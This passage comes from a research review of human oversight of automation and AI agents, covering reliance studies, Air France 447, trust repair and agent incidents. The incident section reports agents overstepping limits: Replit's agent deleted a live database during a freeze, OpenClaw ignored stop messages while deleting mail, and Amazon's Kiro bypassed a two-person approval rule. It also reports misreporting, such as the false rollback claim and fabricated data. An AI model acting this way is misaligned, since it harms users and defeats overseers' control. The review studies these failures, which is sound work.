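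*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared teams checking whether published findings in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams did better when people were in charge than when the AI led, but people using AI did no better than people working without it.

Perhaps the experiments give people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 studies in the 2024 review, found that most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people can't learn which of the AI's answers to doubt. Studies that provided it showed somewhat better results for the human-AI pair, but this evidence is tentative, and the studies differed in many other ways. The reanalysis calls for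 experiments that vary the feedback directly.

### Quiz players and their AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in a live quiz tournament, which offered plenty of feedback. The players, in nine teams, chose teammates from a pool of 16 AI agents. At first they knew only the agents' nicknames and had to judge the agents by how they played.

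In one part of the game, any teammate could buzz in with an answer, and a wrong one could lose the team points and bar everyone on it from answering that question. Players had to decide in advance whether to let an AI agent answer or mute it. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

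The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, but the teams' timing was poor. They muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, when the agent might already have lost them points. When they muted too early, they did so nearly ten questions too soon on average and missed out on useful help. Gor and colleagues suggest letting people switch an agent off by topic, because players who muted an agent that was weak on music also lost its help on literature, even if it was strong there.

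In the other part, each team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers, which would require hindsight, would have scored 77.6%. The teams therefore achieved complementary performance, though the questions were deliberately written to give people and AI different strengths. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed.

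Gor and colleagues report that players rarely relied on the AI too much, giving up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases. This measure leaves out the roughly half of all cases in which players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs. In those cases, they took an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and about a quarter of the answers they took were wrong. Taking the AI's answer is good strategy in a quiz, where a likely answer is better than none, but it means players often accepted mistakes they didn't know enough to spot.

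Teams also tended to keep a wrong answer when one agent backed it, failing to switch 64.5% of the time even though the other agent had the right answer. Confidence scores helped little, and players who relied on them were right in 52.3% of cases. With practice, the teams got better at choosing the right answer when the agents disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. This fits the argument about feedback, although no comparison group played without feedback.

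### Do explanations help?

Explanations can expose an AI's mistakes or make them more convincing. In the quiz, the explanations that players trusted tended to quote the question or echo its wording. The best predictors of a correct answer were an explanation's understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. One feature, citing specific evidence from the question, predicted both trust and correctness. Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited such evidence. The data are correlational, and agents may have given better explanations on easier questions.

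The reanalysis of the 2024 review found a similar split. Explanations were associated with better results than either partner could achieve alone when participants also learned whether they had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. So explanations seem to reduce overreliance mainly when people can check them against something they can see, or can learn from outcomes which kinds of explanation to distrust. Participants in the deference trial could do neither with a fluent argument, because no outcome would ever show which option was right.

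### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can review them and keeps asking for approval, so users get tired and stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the knowledge needed to recognise a bad step. If developers then retrain the agent using approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

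The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the last one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their evidence for loss of skill comes from studies of critical thinking, users' own reports and early measurements of brain activity in people who write essays with AI. They present the retraining loop as a possibility and don't document a case of it.

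Loss of skill may depend on what the AI does for the user. *CauProphet* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students practised with an AI that could give full answers, with one designed to give hints, or without AI. Both AI groups scored higher in practice. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the AI that could give full answers scored 5.4 points lower (out of 100) than those who had practised without AI. The hint group scored 0.4 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These students were still learning, so the result doesn't show how quickly an expert's skills fade, but it does support Mitchell and colleagues' claim that design matters.

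Expertise is worth protecting because it helps people check an agent's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals using an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave parts unfinished so they could break the task down and examine the agent's output.

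To keep people thinking, Mitchell and colleagues recommend having users record their own view before seeing the agent's, answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?", or regularly do the work without AI. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The evidence on recording a view first is mixed. Quiz players who started with a correct answer kept it 98% of the time, but analysts in the deference trial often abandoned a position once the agent argued against it. The players may have kept their answers because they knew a fact, while the analysts were choosing between two reasonable methods. Neither study compared people who recorded a view first with people who didn't, so neither can show how much doing so helps.

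In some studies of older automation, training reduced errors of commission but not of omission, although training for student pilots did reduce omissions. Ordinary experience doesn't seem to eliminate complacency.

People may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. The quiz players did adapt within a few hours, but they found out quickly when an agent was wrong, while someone whose agent deletes the wrong file may not find out for months.

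### What does the EU AI Act ask of overseers?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and interpret its output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

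The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. So whether Article 14 already applies to a system depends on its type and on the outcome of that proposal.

The duty to stay alert to overreliance may be the hardest to meet, since people can follow a system closely without realising how much it has influenced them. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules like these list what overseers must do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether the situation recovers. An approval button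 alone is little evidence of human control. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the review describes the request as "notification rather than control".

Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include measuring detection by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the overseer finds. Planting errors might also make overseers more vigilant, because they can expect to find more mistakes and so each check is more worthwhile. Overseers who are told what they missed can also better estimate how many real errors they are letting through.

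## How do people respond to a surprise they notice?

Someone who notices a surprise has to work out what happened, decide whether to take over or wait, and later decide how much to trust the system. These steps don't always come in that order. A pilot whose autopilot switches itself off must fly the aircraft before knowing why it switched off, and can make things worse by acting on a wrong guess.

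### Mode errors and automation surprises

Many machines respond differently to the same action depending on their mode. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode, such as typing a password with caps lock on. That mistake is easy to discover because the login fails straight away. Mode errors are harder to discover when the machine has changed mode by itself, or when the effects take minutes to appear.

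*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) covers surprises that can occur in an aircraft cockpit, including those where the automation fails to do something the crew expected. Such a surprise starts when the crew is wrong about what the system is set up to do. The same can happen in a car. A driver sets the cruise control to 110 km/h on a motorway, brakes for an exit and presses "resume" on a side road. The car accelerates towards 110 because the system has kept that speed in memory. The system is working as designed, so a driver who looks for a fault won't find one.

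Besides mode errors, automation surprises can come from mode changes that nobody commanded or saw. Cockpit displays show the current mode, but pilots have to remember to read it, and they are least likely to do so when busy.

### The loss of Air France 447

In 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, describes a crew who noticed immediately that something was wrong but never worked out what was happening to the aircraft.

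The captain left two co-pilots in the cockpit and went to rest at about 2:02 UTC, as the aircraft cruised at 35,000 feet through cloud and light turbulence. The co-pilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours; the other was 37 and had 6,547. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy. Neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude.

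At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the system that controlled engine thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. An alarm sounded, but the crew had no advance notice, and no message on their screens identified the cause. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The pilot at the controls instead raised it, to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. His colleague said, "we've lost the speeds".

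The colleague read out some of the messages on the screen, noticed that they were climbing and asked the pilot several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The airspeed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at roughly 10,000 feet per minute.

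The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on measurements of the wing's angle to the air, which the computers rejected whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the measurements valid and set the warning off again. At least twice, the pilot reacted by pulling up, which silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

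The BEA considers the pilot's first sharp movement fairly easy to explain as startle, but finds it harder to explain why he kept pulling up. It offers several possibilities. The struggle to keep the wings level may have taken all his attention. One message listed a maximum speed but no minimum, so he may have thought the danger was flying too fast. He may also have followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished and reappeared several times. Just before the long stall warning, they came back in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and neither pilot called out the change. If he followed them believing they would hold the cruising altitude, as the BEA thinks likely, he made a mode error.

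When earlier crews lost their airspeed readings while cruising, none applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. It would therefore be a mistake to blame all this on two unusually poor pilots. Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator some months before, but the exercise produced no error messages, and the real failure produced many. They knew the speeds were wrong but didn't connect this with the procedure they had practised.

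The autopilot was no longer flying, so somebody had to take the controls, but the pilot needed to do very little with the nose. Even in its backup mode, the A330 tended to hold level flight, and moderate corrections to keep the wings level would have been enough at first. He would soon have had to do more, because the engines were producing less thrust than level flight required. Crews who lose their airspeed readings can set the nose angle and thrust to known values, which keeps the aircraft safe while they find out whether the probes, the displays or the computers have failed. Similarly, a person surprised by an AI agent can often pause it while they look for the cause, provided that leaving the job half-finished does no harm.

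The A330 accident is evidence about how people respond when they suddenly have to take over a job from a machine, with a list of symptoms but no diagnosis. It is not evidence about how AI behaves, because the aircraft's computers ran on fixed rules.

### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

The two co-pilots never told each other clearly what they were trying to do. One took over the controls, and the other took them back almost at once without announcing it. Team communication during a failure is easier to study in a laboratory, and a group including Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and Nancy Cooke has done so with simulated drone crews.

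*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared drone teams with three kinds of pilot: a computer model of human thinking, an ordinary participant, and a researcher with long practice at coordinating the others. There were ten teams of each kind. In each team, a navigator supplied the route, the pilot flew the drone, and a photographer took pictures of targets. They communicated by text. The photographer had to agree a suitable height and speed with the pilot, then tell the others whether the picture was good. Each team flew five 40-minute missions and met unexpected problems during them.

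Teams with the synthetic pilot solved these problems as often as teams with an ordinary human pilot, and their overall scores were similar, though they took longer or made more mistakes at individual targets. Teams with the expert pilot did better on all these measures. The synthetic pilot could ask for what it needed but was poor at anticipating what its teammates needed. Its human teammates also changed their behaviour, and these teams requested information more than they volunteered it. That habit is a problem during a surprise, because the person who has the vital information may not know that anyone needs it.

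The researchers also measured how repetitive each team's communication was. They recorded who sent a message in each minute, found pairs of minutes with matching patterns, and calculated a score called determinism:

determinism = matches that belong to longer repeated sequences ÷ all matches

Determinism is the percentage of matching pairs that belong to longer sequences. Crews with the synthetic pilot tended to be rigid, with high scores, while crews with an ordinary pilot were erratic. The expert-led crews fell in between, which the researchers suggest helped them adapt to the unexpected. In three sample teams, determinism was 52% with the synthetic pilot, 34% with an ordinary pilot and 47% in the expert-led crew.

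This is hard to turn into a design target. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a high-performing crew with an ordinary pilot scored 46%, and another high-performing crew scored 77.6%. The expert pilots also differed from the others in skill, so their teams may have recovered better because of what the pilots said, and the pattern of messages may have been a by-product.

That earlier experiment showed that people's beliefs about a teammate affect how they work together. The pilot was always human, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in some crews that it was synthetic. These crews planned less, gave the pilot more suggestions and handled targets less efficiently. They also liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload.

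A later experiment added deliberate failures. Each team flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart, with a trained researcher imitating the synthetic pilot. Some failures affected the displays, for example by showing the wrong details for the next target. Others affected the pilot itself, and there was also a cyber-attack. With practice, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot failures. They handled the attack badly, but it came only in the final mission, which also had the heaviest workload, so the attack itself may not have been harder.

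Teams that communicated more flexibly during failures tended to recover from more of them. In one crew that overcame all three kinds of failure in the final mission, every member sent more messages during each failure. A weaker crew did this only during the display failure, and its navigator sent nothing while the pilot was malfunctioning. The two crews differed more clearly in whether members communicated when something went wrong than in their determinism scores, which were 48% and 54%.

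### How trust changes after an error

Once the immediate problem is over, people must decide whether to rely on the system next time. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is better than the alternative. People were more forgiving of a human adviser. Other researchers have since found cases where people prefer algorithms to human judgement, and the early work used much simpler tools than today's AI.

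In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

More errors therefore reduced use, but not by much. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt on average, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. The tool's apparent value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst conditions but bids fell by only six, so participants seem to have undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one. Some of that may be because they doubted their own ability to instruct the tool, since someone else wrote the instructions in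 the demonstration.

The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems less predictable. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. People accept calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, the errors always fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so the pattern was fairly easy to spot. A tool that failed on diagrams with an obscure feature might have lost more users.

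People also carry expectations from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. For every ten percentage points higher that people estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher.

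Biswas and colleagues describe this as a failure to reset, as they would expect a rational user to do. That standard may be too strict, since a system's skill at one task can be some evidence of its skill at another. But AI often performs very unevenly across tasks, so a user impressed by its grammar may accept a bad itinerary.

Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The benchmark was Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence. In a common version, a person's starting belief counts as a number of imagined past successes, a, and failures, b. After s real successes and f real failures, the estimated accuracy should be

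(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose a user starts with the equivalent of having seen an AI succeed eight times and fail twice, so they expect it to be right 80% of the time. If they then see it fail five times in a row, their estimate should fall to 8/15, or about 53%. A user who lowers the estimate by only half as much would still expect the AI to be right about 67% of the time.

People can abandon a tool after one mistake even if their opinion of it has hardly changed, because a small change in belief can reverse an all-or-nothing choice about whether to use it. This behaviour, known as algorithm aversion, may therefore look like an overreaction even when the change in belief is small. Someone who thinks the AI is right 72% of the time and that she is right 70% of the time will use it. If one error lowers her estimate of the AI to 69%, she'll stop. A designer who sees users leave after an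 error therefore can't assume that they now think the tool is bad.

### Who gets the blame?

How much trust people lose after an error, and in whom, depends on who they think caused it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. The technician made either two mistakes or none. In some versions, an AI system checked the work, either automatically or when the technician asked. In others, the technician used a reference book. Every mistake was corrected, and every scan ended successfully.

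Kim and colleagues combined the results with those of a similar experiment on academic advice, for a total of 323 participants. The human expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert that the researchers compared, including trust and willingness to use the expert again. The mistakes had no significant effect on trust in the AI, or on trust in the expert and the AI as a team. Because the AI was always right and caught the expert's mistakes, the result doesn't show that people forgive AI more readily than they forgive people. The researchers also didn't test directly whether the human lost significantly more trust than the AI.

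In workplaces where an AI checks people's work, a technician whose slips appear on a screen may therefore seem worse to patients than one whose slips nobody catches. This gives experts a reason to avoid being checked. How expert a technician seems may also depend on how the check starts. In the medical experiment, participants rated technicians as more expert when the AI monitored them automatically (5.71 out of 7) than when the technicians had to ask for its help (4.99).

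Surprises don't always damage trust. In *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023), 55 people were asked to balance and carry a weighted box along a path with a human partner. Those who experienced a surprising event trusted their partner more than those who didn't, even though the task went badly for both groups. They blamed themselves, their partner and the event fairly evenly. Going through a difficulty together may build trust when the partner clearly didn't cause it. It's uncertain whether this would happen with a robot, because it can be hard to tell whether the robot caused the problem. Hsiung and colleagues cite a hospital where, when a delivery robot behaved inexplicably, nurses blamed their co-workers for disturbing it.

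### What repairs trust?

A robot can lose a teammate's trust by refusing a request for a reason the teammate can't see, even if the robot has made no mistake. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 38 people who played a firefighting game alongside a robot. Halfway through, the player called for help with a fire and the robot declined because it was helping someone else out of the building. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help with an evacuation first. In both versions, the robot came back to help after 30 seconds.

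Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals during the game.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Explaining the refusal did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal first and consider the reason later. If so, a designer who measured trust only right after a refusal might wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed.

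A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points with the curt message and by 5.79 with the explanation. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops were nearly the same size, so this measure doesn't show that the explanation helped. With 19 players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference or exaggerated one.

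Other research on repairing trust has mixed results. Webb and colleagues cite a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found none worked best consistently. Apologies can help when people think the robot failed through lack of skill. Timing also mattered in a simulated emergency that Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner described in 2015. A robot that had made a mistake could regain people's trust by apologising or promising to do better when it next asked them to follow it, but not by doing so straight after the mistake. When a robot failed repeatedly, none of the four strategies fully restored trust.

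### Is repaired trust better calibrated?

Experiments on trust repair usually count a return to the original level of trust as success, but that is a good result only if the original level was accurate. Suppose a robot comes when called 60% of the time, but its user expects it to come 90% of the time. After the robot refuses once, the user's expectation falls to 60%, which is correct. A persuasive explanation then raises it back to 90%. By the usual measure the repair succeeded, but the user again overestimates the robot's reliability by 30 percentage points.

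In the firefighting game, the robot's explanation was true, and it probably made players' beliefs more accurate by giving them less reason to suspect that the robot wasn't committed to the team. It could also have helped them predict when the robot would refuse again, but Webb and colleagues measured trust, not prediction. A robot that invented an evacuation might have recovered just as much trust. To test calibration, researchers could vary whether the robot's reasons were good or bad, then see whether players relied on it more only when the reasons were good.

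The explanation that restores the most trust may not be the true one. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment in which a robot departed from the route a person had given it. The robot regained the most trust when it blamed outside circumstances and the least when it blamed its own lack of integrity. Developers who trained a system to maximise users' trust could therefore end up teaching it to make excuses. When people stop accepting apologies from a robot that keeps failing, their trust may be about right even though the attempt to repair it has failed.

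An explanation is more useful for calibrating trust if it helps the user predict the next failure. "Sorry, I made a mistake" doesn't do this, and a chatbot can apologise and then repeat the mistake. "I can't read handwriting reliably" may lower trust for handwriting tasks while protecting it for others, which could also limit the spillover that Biswas and colleagues found. There is some evidence that it helps to give such information before anything goes wrong. In a drone-crew experiment reported in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and McNeese, 2021), training that stressed the agent's shortcomings appeared to calibrate people's expectations and maintain their trust.

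## What goes wrong when people delegate tasks to AI agents?

An AI agent can take dozens of steps between messages from its user. If a step is wrong, the agent may have deleted a file, sent a message or spent money before the user checks. Researchers have studied such failures through news reports, users' complaints, staged tests and logs of real work. These sources differ on what usually goes wrong, and most provide little information about how often failures happen.

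### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI agent from the software company Replit. He was "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that, during a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his company's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

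The agent then gave Lemkin false information about the damage. It told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin also said that the agent had tried to hide the deletion by fabricating reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

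When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after some queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, although news reports quoted it like a confession. A language model produces explanations of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, and the agent had been wrong about the rollback. Replit's response is more informative. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database, and the company began automatically separating development from live databases. Before that, the freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with nothing to prevent the agent from breaking it.

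The agent's false report about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

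A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, agent software may compact it by replacing earlier messages with a shorter summary. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Weeks of success on the test inbox couldn't have revealed this problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

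Yue's screenshot shows her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old emails until she ran to the Mac mini and ended the process.

Tom's Hardware reported that readers later told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop" message. If they were right, she could have stopped it from her phone but didn't know the exact wording. Lemkin also seems not to have known about a feature that could have helped him. An accurate mental model of an agent therefore has to include how to stop it and undo its work, as well as what it is likely to do.

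Accounts of the damage differ. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* says the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says it deleted hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. The database's editors created that entry almost four months after the event and based it on one news report. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Severity rankings based on such entries will repeat their errors.

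### How failures change when agents do more

Incident databases are more useful for identifying kinds of failure. Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University drew 695 incidents, covering 2016 to 2026, from two of these databases for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They read the news reports behind the incidents and grouped the breakdowns into 12 failure modes, assigning some incidents to several modes.

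The researchers also recorded how independently each agent worked. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led the work while a person delegated, approved or observed. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, which appear in many of the low-autonomy incidents.

| Failure mode | What people can't do | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
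|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | Tell that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | See what the agent is doing or will do next | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | Keep the agent within the task | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Notice an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
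| No timely intervention | Act on a visible failure in time | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Regain control after trying to | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | Count on the agent to behave as it did before | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Confine old permissions to their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Dependency | Manage without the agent | 49 | 5 |

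All 12 modes occurred at both levels. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because they derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. Their more useful finding is that the same failure takes a different form when the agent does more by itself.

When people delegate tasks to AI agents, errors can go unnoticed. At low autonomy, the error is usually in something a person will read. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government an A$440,000 report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the error can go straight into use. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check that let in unauthorised users and kept out authorised ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

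An agent's work takes many steps, so a user could in principle stop it partway, but the agent may act too fast for the user to intervene. For example, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds.

Mistakes by AI agents are harder to repair because someone has to undo an action. Microsoft's Copilot failed seriously when it falsely accused a German journalist of crimes he had reported on, and the accusations returned three days after their removal, but a false statement can at least be withdrawn. While trying to clear one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent wiped an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

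Agents can also harm people who have never used them. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list to test what it could do, then couldn't restore the person's place. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

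The researchers conclude that how an agent fails depends less on the model's competence than on how people deploy it, especially how much it does before a person is involved again. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent that could only report back would have returned a list.

The incidents alone can't prove this, because the high-autonomy cases mostly involve newer products, and a model that understood the request better might not have bought the eggs. Qu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, in different coding agents. It overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks for approval by default. The largest gap they found between two models in the same agent was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 26.6 points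 between these two agents.

The counts in the table don't show how common each failure is in use. Journalists favour severe outcomes and consumer products, and a company that catches an agent's mistake internally has little reason to publicise it. The databases also miss many incidents that do become public. The Carnegie Mellon researchers took 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from one database and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, by catching two samples and counting the animals that turn up twice:

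estimated total = (first sample × second sample) ÷ overlap = (20 × 16) ÷ 6 ≈ 53

The two databases together held 30 of these incidents, so by this estimate they missed over 40%. The estimate is rough because only six incidents appeared in both databases, and the same incident may have different titles in each.

### What users complain about

Users' complaints cover smaller failures that never reach the news. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed 23 categories of failure and used a language model to search the posts. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers left out cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task, because they wanted to study how agents carry out delegated work. Six categories made up two-thirds of the failures.

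| Category | What the agent does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Reports actions it never took | 10.3% |
| Resource inefficiency | Uses far more time or money than the task needs | 9.1% |
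| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |

Few of these failures are newsworthy. For example, one user's agent got stuck in a loop, apologising 64 times and trying to stop itself 294 times.

The number of posts about a failure partly reflects how much it annoys people and how good a story it makes. To get closer to users' actual experience, the researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. Participants first described a failure from memory. Each then read scenarios about five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Each category was judged by 14 to 17 people.

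People did not reliably recall delegation failures. Only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure from memory, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. Of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it from memory.

The researchers compared rankings of the failure categories using Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Rho was −0.06 between what people had experienced and what they recalled, and 0.03 between what they had experienced and how often each failure appeared on Reddit. So neither memory nor post counts indicated which failures these users had encountered most often.

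The survey is also a limited measure of how often failures happen, because respondents reported only whether one had ever happened. An agent that flatters its user every day counts the same as one that did so once. With about 16 people per category, one or two answers can change the ranking.

Participants rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious categories to be harder to notice (rho = −0.61). Bypassing security controls had the highest average severity, at 4.24 out of 5, and they expected it to be hard to notice. A hidden failure may seem worse because users can't limit damage they don't know about.

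These ratings are expectations, since nobody tested whether participants could detect the failures. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than participants who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. But someone whose agent bypassed a security control without their knowledge would have said it had never happened to them. The survey therefore probably underestimates how often people experience the failures they consider most serious.

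### How often do agents exceed their authority in tests?

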